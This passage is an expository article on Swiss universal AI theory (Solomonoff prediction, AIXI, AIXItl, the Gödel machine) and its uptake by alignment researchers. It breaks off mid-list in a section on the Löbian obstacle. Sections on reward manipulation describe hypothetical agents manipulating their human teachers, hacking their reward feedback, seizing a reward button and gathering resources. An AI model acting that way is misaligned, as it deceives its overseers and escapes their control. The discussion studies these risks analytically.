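# Swiss universal AI theory and its absorption into alignment research

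## The Lugano institute and the ideas its theory was built from

Universal AI is a mathematical theory of agents that learn to act well in any computable environment without prior knowledge of it. Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Shane Legg developed it and some related designs from 2000 on at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence (IDSIA), near Lugano, Switzerland. The best-known results are AIXI, a definition of an ideal agent; the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself; and a formal measure of intelligence. Nobody can build AIXI as defined, because it would need unlimited computation. Legg wrote in his Lugano doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), that AIXI had so far been used mainly to study machine superintelligence mathematically.

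Most of the Lugano authors hoped that such machines would one day exist, but many of the people who took up their definitions feared that they would. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Their central worry is that a system very good at maximising a stated objective may do so in ways nobody wanted. A precise definition of the best possible maximiser gives them something to prove theorems about.

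The Singularity Institute, an American non-profit, formed in 2000 around the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It was one of the first organisations to treat the safety of smarter-than-human AI as a research problem. It changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

### An institute in Ticino

Angelo Dalle Molle, an Italian entrepreneur and philanthropist, founded IDSIA in 1988 (the Dalle Molle Foundation's *Angello Dalle Molle* gives 1987). He wanted creative research free of university bureaucracy, according to USI, the university in Lugano that now runs the institute with SUPSI, a university of applied sciences. Public money and Dalle Molle's foundation funded IDSIA in its first years, but by 1993 the canton was considering closing it. Mauro Martinoni, a former cantonal official, recalls in USI (2023), a report on the institute's 35th anniversary,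 that he went to inspect it and met "a gentleman in shorts and T-shirt". Talks with two of the staff, Luca Maria Gambardella and Carlo Lepori, gave him some hope for the institute. About ten years after its founding, affiliation with the new local universities secured its future but ended its independence from universities.

Schmidhuber became a director in 1995, after a doctorate in Munich and a postdoctoral stay in Boulder, Colorado, according to ALaRI's *Schmidhuber Jürgen*. The theory suited his view of the field. Practical AI had a poor reputation among theoretical computer scientists, and Niklaus Wirth, the creator of the programming language Pascal, had compared it to astrology. In *2006*, an essay on the history of AI, Schmidhuber (2006) argued that the field was at last turning from rules of thumb into a formal science, with theorems that are "for eternity" rather than heuristics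 that better ones replace the next year.

Hutter arrived in 2000, with a doctorate in particle physics from Munich and some years at a medical software company behind him. In *Research Projects of Marcus Hutter*, he names two goals he has held since early youth, a physical theory of everything and artificial intelligence. Both reflect a taste for one compact equation that covers all cases. *Marcus' Artificial Intelligence Page* lists the people hired to work on AIXI, with Legg as a doctoral student and Jan Poland as a postdoctoral researcher in 2003. Daniil Ryabko followed as a postdoctoral researcher in 2005. Another colleague, Alexey Chernov, encouraged Legg to turn some short proofs on the limits of prediction into a full paper. By 2008 Hutter had moved to the Australian National University in Canberra, but the work continued in Lugano, where Mark Ring was writing about self-modifying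 agents in 2011.

Much of the money for this came from the Swiss National Science Foundation, the country's public funder of basic research. In his thesis, Legg credits two of its grants and adds that many agencies will not support "such blue-sky research". According to USI's *General methods for Search and reinforcement Learning*, the Foundation also funded a twelve-month project from April 2002 on search and learning algorithms that draw on the mathematics described below. Universal AI was a small part of the institute's work. USI's *Juergen Schmidhuber* lists 39 completed projects, and only three have universal induction, general search or Kolmogorov complexity in their titles. Most of the rest are about neural networks and robots.

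This work was done in Switzerland with Swiss funding, but Hutter and Schmidhuber came from Munich and Legg from New Zealand. They wrote their papers in English, including Hutter's December 2000 technical report on AIXI, and Legg submitted his thesis in English to a university in an Italian-speaking canton. It is therefore fair to call the work non-Anglophone in origin, but readers in Britain and America did not have to wait for translations.

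### Learning by weighing programs

The older half of the theory comes from Ray Solomonoff, an American who worked on prediction from the 1950s and later spent a sabbatical at IDSIA. He asked how to continue a sequence when one knows nothing about its source. Infinitely many rules fit any finite run of data. Legg's example is 1, 3, 5, 7. The odd numbers continue it with 9, but the formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) gives the same four numbers and then 33. Almost everyone expects 9, and a theory of prediction has to make that preference exact. It should also keep the odder rule as a possibility, since that rule fits the data too.

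Bayesian updating does part of the job. Each hypothesis h starts with a prior probability P(h), and after some data D its probability becomes

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D).

Data raise the probability of the hypotheses that made them likely and lower the probability of the others. Suppose a coin is either fair, double-headed or double-tailed, and each possibility starts at 1/3. Four heads in a row rule out the double-tailed coin. A fair coin had one chance in 16 of producing them and a double-headed coin was certain to, so the probability of the fair coin drops to 1/17 and that of the double-headed one rises to 16/17. Averaging the two remaining hypotheses' predictions for the next toss, weighted by their probabilities, gives heads a chance of 33/34.

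One way to choose the priors is to give every hypothesis an equal share, but this is not neutral, because the shares depend on how one divides up the possibilities. A fair coin starts at 1/3 with the three hypotheses above, but at 1/2 if the only hypotheses are "fair" and "biased". Equal shares are impossible over an infinite list of hypotheses, because they cannot add up to one.

Solomonoff's answer was to take programs as the hypotheses and their length as the guide to the priors. A universal Turing machine is a machine that can run any program; an ordinary computer would be one if it had endless memory and never broke down. Programs for it are strings of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces x on the chosen machine:

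K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x },

where U is the machine and ℓ(p) the length of program p in bits. A string of a million ones is simple, since a very short program prints it. A typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than the string itself.

Switching from one universal machine to another changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, because any universal machine can imitate any other with a fixed piece of extra code. This constant hardly matters for long strings, but for short ones it can be larger than the complexity being measured.

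Solomonoff outlined the idea of complexity in a 1960 report, and the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov reached it independently in 1963 and 1964. Vitanyi's *Ray Solomonoff, Founding Father of Algorithmic Information Theory* describes complexity as a by-product of Solomonoff's search for a single prior that could stand in for every other prior in Bayes' rule.

That single prior is the Solomonoff prior. Feed the machine a program whose bits come from a fair coin. Each particular program of length ℓ then turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so every extra bit halves its weight. The prior probability that a sequence begins with the string x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

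M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output starts with x.

The machine must use a code in which no valid program is the beginning of another, so that the weights add up to no more than one. Short programs contribute most of the sum, so M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)). Simpler strings get higher probability, but every string that a program can print gets a probability above zero.

For example, suppose the data so far are 0101 and only two programs fit them. Program A is 5 bits long and prints 01 over and over. Program B is 8 bits long and prints 0101 followed by ones forever. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/256, so A counts eight times as much as B, and the next bit is predicted to be 0 with probability 8/9 and 1 with probability 1/9.

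Suppose the next bit is 1. Program A predicted 0, so its weight falls to zero and no later data can raise it again. B keeps its weight of 1/256 and, as the only program left, now has all of the probability. The full theory also includes longer programs that fit the data. One of these, C, is 11 bits long and prints 01011 followed only by zeros. With C included, its share of the total weight rises from 1/73 before the new bit to 1/9 after it. B now has eight times the weight of C, the same ratio that A had to B. The learner has moved to the next simplest explanation without anyone having to propose it.

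Some programs print the observed data and then nothing more. Their weight counts towards the data so far but not towards either possible next bit, so the raw predictions for 0 and 1 add up to a little less than one. Later papers call the missing part the semimeasure loss. Solomonoff preferred to rescale the predictions to add up to one.

A large drawback is that neither K nor M is computable. No program can work out K for every x, however long it runs, whereas a program that played perfect chess by trying every line of play would be impractically slow but would eventually finish. One can estimate K by running all programs shorter than the best one found so far, for longer and longer, and lowering the estimate whenever one of them halts having printed x. The estimate sinks towards the true value, but some short program may still be running, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can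 tell whether a running program will ever stop. So one never knows when the estimate has reached the true value. M can be approached from below, by adding the weight of each program once its output proves to start with x, but one never learns how much weight is still to come. In practice people use a file compressor as a crude stand-in for K.

An uncomputable predictor is worth studying because of a theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. The theorem applies to any sequence of bits generated by a computable process, including a random one such as a biased coin. At each step, the error is the difference between the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives to the next bit and the true probability. The expected sum of the squared errors over the whole infinite sequence is finite, so the errors must approach zero. In Legg's version, the sum is at most (ln 2)/2 times the Kolmogorov complexity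 of the process, so it is below 35 for a process that takes 100 bits to describe. Vitanyi gives the example of a sequence in which every even bit is a binary digit of π and every odd bit is random. The predictor ends up giving a probability close to 1 to the correct value of each even bit and a probability of one half to each possible value of an odd bit.

The proof depends on one inequality. The prior is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a weighted average over all computable processes in which a process μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)). An average of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of its terms, so the predictor's probability for any data is never less than 2^(−K(μ)) times the true one. This limits the predictor's total error by an amount that depends only on the complexity of the true process. The proof needs the assumption that the source is computable, which is weak by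 the standards of statistics. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter (2000) thought sequence prediction could be regarded as "essentially solved" if one ignores computation.

### From predicting to acting

A predictor observes but does not act. This is enough for forecasting the movements of the planets, which do not depend on anyone's forecast. A chess player also has to predict the opponent, but even a perfect forecast of the opponent's reply to every move is not enough to choose a move. The player also needs a goal and a way to search for actions that lead to it.

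The Lugano researchers took their framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. The agent and its environment interact in cycles. In cycle k, the agent sends an action a_k to the environment, which returns an observation o_k and a numerical reward r_k. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action from the whole history so far. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. In his report, Hutter models the agent and environment as two Turing machines that share one tape for actions and another for perceptions, and each machine also has private tapes. The agent's program therefore lies outside the world it acts on, and the reward is one part of its input.

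The agent tries to maximize expected utility, which here means expected total reward, the sum of the rewards in all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Legg illustrates this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if the guess is right. With fair coins, guesses of 0, 1 and 2 win an average of 25, 50 and 25 cents, so the player should always guess 1. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, guessing 2 wins an average of 81 cents, and a player who started out guessing 1 should notice and switch.

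Over many cycles, one must also decide how much later rewards count. Legg compares an agent that earns 0.5 in every cycle with one that averages 0.1 for 90 cycles while it explores and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first has earned 50 and the second 19, but after 1,000 the totals are 500 and 919. Which agent is better depends on the lifespan chosen, or on a discount that shrinks rewards the further off they are. Hutter's report uses a lifespan of m cycles, so the value of a policy is the expected sum r_1 + … + r_m. To find the best action, the agent works through every possible future, averaging over the environment's responses and taking the maximum over its own actions.

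This procedure needs the true probabilities of the environment's responses. These are usually unknown, except in cases like backgammon, where they come from dice. In 2000, Hutter replaced them with a version of Solomonoff's prior in which the programs read the agent's actions and print observations and rewards. The result is AIXI. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) conceded that the convergence results for such an agent are much weaker than those for passive prediction. He had already identified one reason in his 2000 report: Solomonoff's theorem covers the history that actually happens, while a planner has to compare that history with the ones that would follow from actions it never takes. An agent that never opens a door gets no data about the room behind it, so its beliefs about that room can stay wrong forever.

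## AIXI, a definition of the best possible agent (2000 to 2005)

Hutter seems to have devised AIXI before he came to Lugano. His first report on it, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, appeared in April 2000 and lists a street address in Munich but no institution. A shorter report from December 2000 lists IDSIA's address. Legg dates Hutter's extension of Solomonoff's theory to the late 1990s. The first report already defines the agent, argues for its optimality and describes a version that needs only limited computing time. Hutter published the main optimality theorems in 2002, while at IDSIA, and his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* in 2005. In both reports of 2000 he called the agent AIξ, after the Greek letter xi, his symbol for the universal prior, which the name AIXI spells in Latin letters.

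Hutter wanted a definition of the best possible agent because he thought AI lacked one. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), an introduction to the theory, he pointed out that perfect chess would be trivial with unlimited computation but driving a car would not, because nobody had stated exactly what problem a driver has to solve. He offered AIXI as a mathematical statement of the whole AI problem.

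### The equation

In cycle k, AIXI takes the action

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} (r_k + … + r_m) × Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q)).

Here q is a program that acts as the environment. As before, U is the universal machine, ℓ is program length and m is the agent's lifespan. The term "arg max" picks the action that maximizes the expression to its right. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out, starting at the right-hand end.

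The last sum is calculated for one complete history at a time, which consists of the actual actions, observations and rewards so far, followed by one imagined continuation up to cycle m. It adds up the weights, under the Solomonoff prior, of all programs that output exactly those observations and rewards when given those actions. The sum excludes any program that gets a past observation or reward wrong, as Solomonoff's prediction does, and AIXI learns only through this elimination.

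AIXI multiplies this total weight by r_k + … + r_m, the reward that the imagined continuation would bring. It then works backwards from its last cycle, m. For each possible action in that cycle, it adds up the products for all the observations and rewards that could follow, and keeps the action with the largest sum. It does the same for cycle m − 1, assuming it will take the best action in cycle m, and so on back to the current cycle, k.

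The maximisations and sums have to alternate because a later action can depend on what the agent has seen by then. If all the maximisations came first, AIXI would have to fix all its actions in advance. Once it has worked back to a_k, it takes that action, receives a real observation and reward, and repeats the entire calculation for the next cycle.

The weights do not add up to one, but dividing them all by the same number would not change the ranking of the actions. The definition also covers environments with an element of chance, because they can be written as mixtures of deterministic programs. The only assumption about the world is that some computable probability distribution generates what the agent sees. Somebody still has to choose the possible actions and percepts, the lifetime m and the machine U, though Hutter expected the choice of machine to matter only slightly.

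### Two programs and a decision

Suppose an agent can go left or right in every cycle, and only two programs could describe its environment. Program A is 2 bits long and gives a reward of 0.5 for left and 0 for right. Program B is 4 bits long and gives a reward of 0.5 for left and 1 for right. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/16, which normalise to 0.8 and 0.2.

Going left gives the agent no information about which program is correct, because both predict the same payment. Going right once distinguishes them. If the reward is 0, the agent rules out B and goes left from then on. If the reward is 1, it rules out A and keeps going right. Over m cycles, the two plans earn the following totals.

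| Plan | If A is true (0.8) | If B is true (0.2) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 0.5m | 0.5m | 0.5m |
| Try right first | 0.5(m − 1) | m | 0.6m − 0.4 |

Trying right first has a higher expected total reward than always choosing left when 0.6m − 0.4 is greater than 0.5m, so the agent explores only if it has more than four cycles. Over four cycles, both plans have an expected total of 2. Over ten, the expected total is 5 for always choosing left and 5.6 for trying right first. An agent that looked only one cycle ahead would never explore, because right has an expected reward of 0.2 in the first cycle and left gives a certain 0.5.

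The threshold of 4 is the ratio of the two weights. If B were 6 bits long, the ratio would be 16 and the agent would need more than 16 cycles to make the experiment worthwhile. Each extra bit doubles the threshold. AIXI therefore investigates an unlikely possibility only when it has enough time to benefit, and it needs no separate rule for occasionally trying new things. In the December report, Hutter expected most problems of balancing exploration against exploitation to vanish if the horizon is long enough or the prior general enough.

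Hutter found that making m infinite to avoid choosing a value can go badly wrong. In his example, an agent can take l days of holiday after every √l consecutive days of work, and only holidays bring reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and then rest for 100. Alternating two days of work with four of holiday would give the agent only about 73 days of holiday. The longer the lifetime, the longer the agent should work first, so an immortal agent puts off its holiday forever and gets no reward, even if it knows the environment perfectly. As an alternative, Hutter considered a horizon that grows with the agent's age, much as people of age k usually plan no more than about k years ahead.

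The same formula covers tasks that AI researchers usually treat separately. In chess, AIXI has to learn the rules from its rewards. It should end up playing the standard best strategy against a perfect opponent, but it can also discover and exploit an imperfect opponent's mistakes. When a teacher supplies worked examples, most of the information comes from the examples, and the agent only has to learn from its rewards that it should imitate them. Hutter argued that learning to imitate takes little information, so AIXI would learn much faster from examples than from rewards alone.

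### In what sense AIXI is the best

Hutter described AIXI as "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible" and later, in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), as a model for "a super intelligent agent". To make the comparison exact, he defined one policy as at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward under the universal prior is at least as high after every possible history. AIXI ranks highest, but only because it maximises the quantity that the ranking uses. He also expected AIXI to be optimal in a stronger sense, that no other program could learn in significantly fewer cycles of interaction. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he labels this a claim, not a theorem.

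He could not prove it in the form one might hope for, and he uses a simple pair of environments to explain why. In one, choosing action 1 in the first cycle leads to heaven, where every reward is 1, and choosing action 0 leads to hell, where every reward is 0. In the other, the actions are swapped. The agent can never leave heaven or hell. An agent that knows which environment it is in earns a total reward of m. An agent that doesn't know has to guess, and either guess leads to hell in one of the two environments, where it earns nothing for the rest of its life. Every agent has this problem, not just AIXI, because no agent has any evidence before its first action.

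An agent may also make many mistakes even when each one is reversible. Suppose that exactly one of a million possible actions earns a reward, and no pattern helps the agent guess which one. Any agent may have to try nearly all of them. The correct action takes about 20 bits to describe, so the possible number of errors doubles with each bit of the environment's complexity. The error bound for Solomonoff's predictor grows only in proportion to complexity. Even when AIXI only has to predict a computable sequence and looks one step ahead, Hutter could prove only the exponential bound. He had a "strong feeling" that a better one exists, because he could not construct a sequence on which AIXI does that badly.

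The strongest positive result concerns self-optimisation. A policy is self-optimising if its average reward per cycle approaches that of the best policy for the true environment as the lifetime grows. No policy can achieve this in all computable environments, because they include the heaven-and-hell pair. But Hutter proved in 2002 that if at least one policy is self-optimising in every environment in a restricted class, then so is an agent that plans as AIXI does but averages only over that class.

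The condition holds for repeated games, prediction tasks and bandit problems, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines. It also holds for ergodic Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the current state and action and the agent can recover from its mistakes. But the theorem concerns a different agent for each class. It does not cover AIXI itself, which averages over all computable environments, including those where a mistake can't be undone.

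AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy earns at least as much reward in every environment and strictly more in at least one. AIXI maximises a weighted average of its rewards over all environments, and every environment has a positive weight. A policy that did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere would therefore have a higher average than AIXI, which is impossible because AIXI's average is the highest.

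Pareto optimality is a weak guarantee. In the example with two programs, trying right first is Pareto optimal, but so is always going left, since it earns half a unit more if A is true. An agent that never explores can therefore have the same property as one that explores sensibly, however long they live. Hutter called Pareto optimality a necessary condition for an optimal agent, and proved a somewhat stronger version in which no other agent can gain a lot in many environments while losing only a little in a few. On his book's web page, he offers 100 to 500 euros for progress on bounds for AIXI's reward over a finite time, which he describes as one of the core open questions about the agent.

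### AIXItl, a version with limited computing time

All these results measure how many cycles an agent needs, not counting how long it computes in each cycle. Hutter illustrates the difference with a message encrypted by RSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number into two primes. An agent that has the public key and the encrypted message has almost nothing left to learn, because a very short program can find the factors by trying every candidate. The program would take an extremely long time to run, but AIXI's definition does not account for running time.

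Hutter's computable substitute, AIXItl, considers only programs that are at most l bits long and use at most time t per cycle. Hutter assumed that some program within these limits behaves intelligently. Nobody knows which one, but there are only about 2^l candidates, so in principle one could run them all in every cycle and take the best action they output. The hard part is identifying the best action without calculating AIXI's expected rewards, which are uncomputable.

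In Hutter's solution, each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. A bad program could be selected by giving a huge estimate, so AIXItl admits only programs with a proof that they never overestimate. Before its first cycle, it generates every string of a fixed length and checks whether each one is such a proof in a fixed system of formal logic. It keeps the programs with valid proofs, except those longer than l bits.

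From then on, AIXItl runs all the remaining programs in each cycle. If a program has produced no output after t steps, AIXItl stops it and sets its estimate to zero. It then takes the action with the highest estimate and receives the next observation and reward. One cycle takes computing time of order t·2^l. The search for proofs happens only once but takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

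Hutter proved that AIXItl's estimates of its reward are, in every situation, at least as high as those of any program that is within the limits and has a short enough proof that it never overestimates. These estimates are guaranteed minimums, so a higher one is a better guarantee, but the theorem does not show that AIXItl always earns more. AIXItl would pass over a program that acts very well but cannot produce a high estimate. It would also pass over one that never overestimates if the proof of this is too long or does not exist. Hutter adds that a program chosen in the middle of a task has to continue a plan that a different program began, and compares this to taking over somebody else's game of chess.

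The factor 2^l makes the construction useless in practice. There are roughly 10^30 programs of 100 bits, which is about the length of twelve characters of ordinary text. A computer that could run a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years to choose one action. Hutter accepted that a direct implementation would work for toy problems at best, but he regarded it as progress to have "reduced the AI problem to (mere) computational questions".

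Practical approximations of AIXI do not cover every computable environment. In 2011 a group that included Hutter published one that uses Monte Carlo methods, sampling possible futures at random instead of working through all of them. It also replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models. Hutter's course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, list tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker among the games that approximations of AIXI have learned from scratch.

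### Hutter on agents that manipulate their rewards

AIXI's rewards come from its environment. Hutter's reason is that humans will eventually be the environment and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". He adds that this does not prevent the agent from becoming more intelligent than its environment, but he does not ask there whether people could still dictate to such an agent. He returns to the matter in the final chapter of the 2005 book (pages 238–239) and, in almost the same words, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*.

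The passage comes from a discussion of robots that can break down. Hutter first explains that a robot rewarded for its work has a reason to maintain itself, since it gets less reward when damaged. But it may still let its battery run flat before it has learned to recharge, and then never get any reward again. It therefore needs some built-in abilities, as animals have reflexes and a protected childhood.

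He then discusses robots whose rewards come from people. He writes that sufficiently intelligent agents may increase their rewards by "psychologically manipulating their human 'teachers ...". He considers this a general social problem that successful AI will cause, not one specific to AIXI, because anything more intelligent than humans can manipulate them.

Hutter writes that if there are no people to manipulate, for example where the rewards serve the agent's survival, AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback". He thinks it would probably resist doing so, because hacking is unlikely to help it survive in the long term, and he suggests that most people avoid hard drugs for the same reason.

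This argument works only if hacking shortens the agent's life. Suppose that honest work earns 0.5 per cycle, and that a robot which fixes its own reward at 1 neglects its battery and stops after ten cycles. Hacking earns it a total of 10, so honest work is better if the robot could have lived for more than 20 cycles. But a robot that fixes its reward at 1 and also keeps its battery charged earns twice as much as an honest robot that lives equally long. Survival matters to AIXI only as a means to more reward, so the equation gives a capable agent no reason to avoid hacking its reward if it can do so safely. Ring and Orseau later studied this possibility with a hypothetical device called the delusion box.

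Hutter may have written the passage in January 2003, but its earliest firm date is that of the 2005 book. The title page of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), a chapter in a Springer volume, has the date 17 January 2003. That is the date of the IDSIA report he first issued as *A Gentle Introduction to The Universal Algorithmic Agent AIXI* (2003). The chapter, whose online preprint dates from 20 January 2007, cannot be an unchanged copy of the report, because it cites works from 2004 and refers readers to the book for details. SUPSI's catalogue lists the original report but has no copy of the text, so the 2003 date remains unconfirmed.

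## The Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself after a proof (2003 onward)

AIXItl searches for proofs only once, before its first cycle, and cannot improve its search method. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program that could rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that looks for improvements, but only after proving that the rewrite would raise its expected utility. He named the design after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements about their own provability. The paper first appeared as an IDSIA report in September 2003, and Schmidhuber was still revising it in December 2006.

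### Solver, axioms and proof searcher

A Gödel machine has a single lifetime of T time steps. Its initial software has two parts, a problem solver and a proof searcher. The problem solver chooses actions in the environment. It can be an ordinary reinforcement learner or even AIXItl, and it does not have to perform well. The proof searcher runs alongside the problem solver and looks for a better program.

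The designer states the goal as a utility function u. Schmidhuber's standard example is expected future reward,

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ],

where s is the state of the machine's memory, Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward at each step and μ is the probability distribution behind the environment's responses. A designer could instead choose the reward in the worst case, for example. Computation uses up time steps, so a machine that thinks for too long loses reward. AIXI's definition ignores this cost.

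The proof searcher reasons from axioms that the designer writes in a formal language.

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory | The instruction pointer moves up by one unless the program jumps |
| Rewards and costs | What inputs and computations are worth | Total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1 |
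| Environment | Whatever the designer knows about its responses | Some computable process generates the inputs |
| Initial state | The memory's contents at the start, including the machine's own code | Bits 7 to 9 are 010 |
| Utility | The goal | The formula for u above |

The machine also has the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability. All these axioms are part of the code they describe. This self-reference causes no problem, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

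The searcher tests proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. This can be much faster than going through all proofs in order of length, as AIXItl does, because a short program can generate a long proof that has a regular structure. A technique can add an axiom to the proof, apply a rule of logic to two earlier lines, delete a line or record a fact that it has read from memory. No other instruction changes the proof, so a technique cannot add an invalid step. The technique also writes a candidate replacement for the machine's software.

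Each technique w has a prior probability P(w), which is higher for shorter programs. The search runs in phases, and in phase i every technique with a probability of at least 2^(−i) gets 2^i × P(w) steps. Suppose a technique has a probability of 2^(−20), about one in a million, and needs 1,000 steps. It will succeed in phase 30, when the whole search has used at most about two billion steps. The search is therefore slower than the best technique by at most a constant factor, but here that factor is about two million. Schmidhuber accepted the slow start because the machine can later rewrite the searcher.

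When a technique asks for a check, the machine looks at the last line of the proof. It acts only if that line is a target theorem:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)].

The switchbit is a single bit of memory that starts at 0. While it remains 0, the current software keeps running and searching. The theorem names a future time t₁ because checking takes time and the comparison has to hold at the moment of the switch. If too little time remains before t₁, the machine does nothing. Otherwise it sets the bit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and starts the replacement program, which can overwrite everything except a few parts of memory that the hardware controls, such as the clock and the inputs.

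### Why a rewrite must beat further search

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite that passes the check has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The machine can therefore accept the first such rewrite it finds without missing a much better one. The short proof relies on the right-hand side of the target theorem, which is the value of continuing with the current software and already includes every rewrite that the software would find later.

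For example, suppose a machine has 100 hours left and earns 1 unit of reward per hour. It finds a program that earns 2 units per hour but has no proof searcher. Switching to it would earn 200 units. If five more hours of searching would find a program that earns 10 units per hour, waiting would earn 5 + 950 = 955. The target theorem is then false, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. If the better program would take 95 hours to find, waiting would earn only 95 + 50 = 145, so the machine should switch. A replacement that earned 2 units per hour and kept searching at the same speed would earn more than waiting in both cases, 960 units in the first and 240 in the second.

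Utility is measured over the rest of the machine's lifetime, so a proof that a new program is better has to take into account how that program will later rewrite itself. Schmidhuber concluded that the machine needs no separate levels for learning, learning to learn and so on.

The theorem is weaker than the word "global" suggests. It compares a rewrite only with what the machine's own proof searcher would find, and it does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. It also follows almost directly from the condition for switching, much as AIXI's top rank follows from the quantity used to rank agents. The axioms can also be consistent but wrong, so if the designer makes a mistake about the hardware, the machine may validly derive that a harmful rewrite is useful.

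Schmidhuber also offered a relaxed version that replaces > with ≥, so a rewrite only has to avoid making things worse. His example is an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that it should set off now and leave the details for later.

### Improvements that the machine cannot prove

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine must therefore ignore some rewrites that would help it. A machine with limited time and memory also misses helpful rewrites whose proofs are too long. Schmidhuber concedes that one can construct environments in which the machine never proves any target theorem.

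This did not worry him, because he thought humans could not do much about an unprovable improvement either. But people often adopt improvements after testing them, without a proof. Programmers do this whenever they release new software, and so do the machine's later descendants when they modify themselves.

Schmidhuber expected many useful proofs to be easy, since the machine only has to show which of two utilities is higher, not calculate either one. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to carry out, the machine does not need to know the exact gain. To compare the Gödel machine with AIXItl, he considered one that starts with AIXItl as its problem solver. AIXItl receives no reward during its long preliminary search for proofs. In an environment where pressing a lever always brings the maximum reward, a short proof could show that the machine should abandon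 the search and start pressing the lever, whereas AIXItl on its own would have to finish the search first.

According to Schmidhuber, the constant factors in AIXItl's running time typically exceed 10^1000. A Gödel machine could in principle remove such factors from its own software, but only after its slow initial searcher found a proof justifying the change.

### What happens to a badly chosen goal

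The machine can also rewrite its utility function, but only after proving that the change is useful according to its present one. Schmidhuber argues that it therefore cannot switch to a bogus function that would give it huge rewards.

The proof requirement protects a bad goal as well as a good one. Suppose the designer rewards the machine whenever two input bits are both 1, because a satisfied user sets them by pressing a button. The utility function refers to the bits, not to the user's satisfaction. If the machine can prove that taking control of the button brings more reward, a rewrite to do so passes the check. A rewrite that changed the goal to satisfying the user would fail, because the machine would then score lower on its current utility function. Ring and Orseau later remarked that a Gödel machine would still use a delusion box. In 2016, Hutter and three co-authors proved theorems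 about when idealised agents keep their goals.

Schmidhuber describes a related case without treating it as a danger. In some environments, the best policy is to repeat a "pleasure center-activating action" forever, as fast as possible. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. He also suggests that a machine with a 100-year life might spend its first ten years using the physical resources around it to build itself faster hardware. Both decisions would be correct under the utility function, whether or not anyone wanted them.

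### Attempts to build one

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber acknowledged that no practical implementation of the Gödel machine existed. He thought building one would probably require a careful choice of the initial axioms and proof searcher. The axioms matter because a machine that must derive every generally useful theorem from scratch may use its entire lifetime doing so.

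Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked on an implementation at IDSIA around 2011 and 2012 and published *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation* in 2012, but no working machine followed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on AI systems that design optimisation algorithms, cites their work and describes a feasible implementation as elusive until agents based on large language models arrived. Those agents dropped the Gödel machine's requirement of proof.

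### The Löbian obstacle

Meanwhile, researchers at the Singularity Institute found a problem that faster hardware would not solve. They wanted to know how an AI that modifies itself could be sure of keeping its goals, and proof seemed the natural tool. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which in turn approve similar ones. They called this tiling, after the repeating pattern. According to the announcement of their 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano helped refine the work at a workshop in November 2012.

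MIRI researchers Fallenstein and Soares presented the problem with a simpler agent in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014). This agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component, the suggester, can propose a different action if it supplies a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. A verifier checks the proof in a formal system F, and the agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Anyone who believes that F proves only true statements can see that this agent does at least as well as its default.

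If the proposed action is to replace the agent with a successor that also uses F and has an equally good default, the agent has to prove that the successor will act well.

1. The agent reads the successor's code. It can prove that the successor will either take its default action or take an action that F proves to be at least as good.
2. To conclude that the action really is at least as good, the agent needs a general principle: if F proves a statement, the statement is true.
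3. The agent reasons in F, so F itself has to prove this principle.
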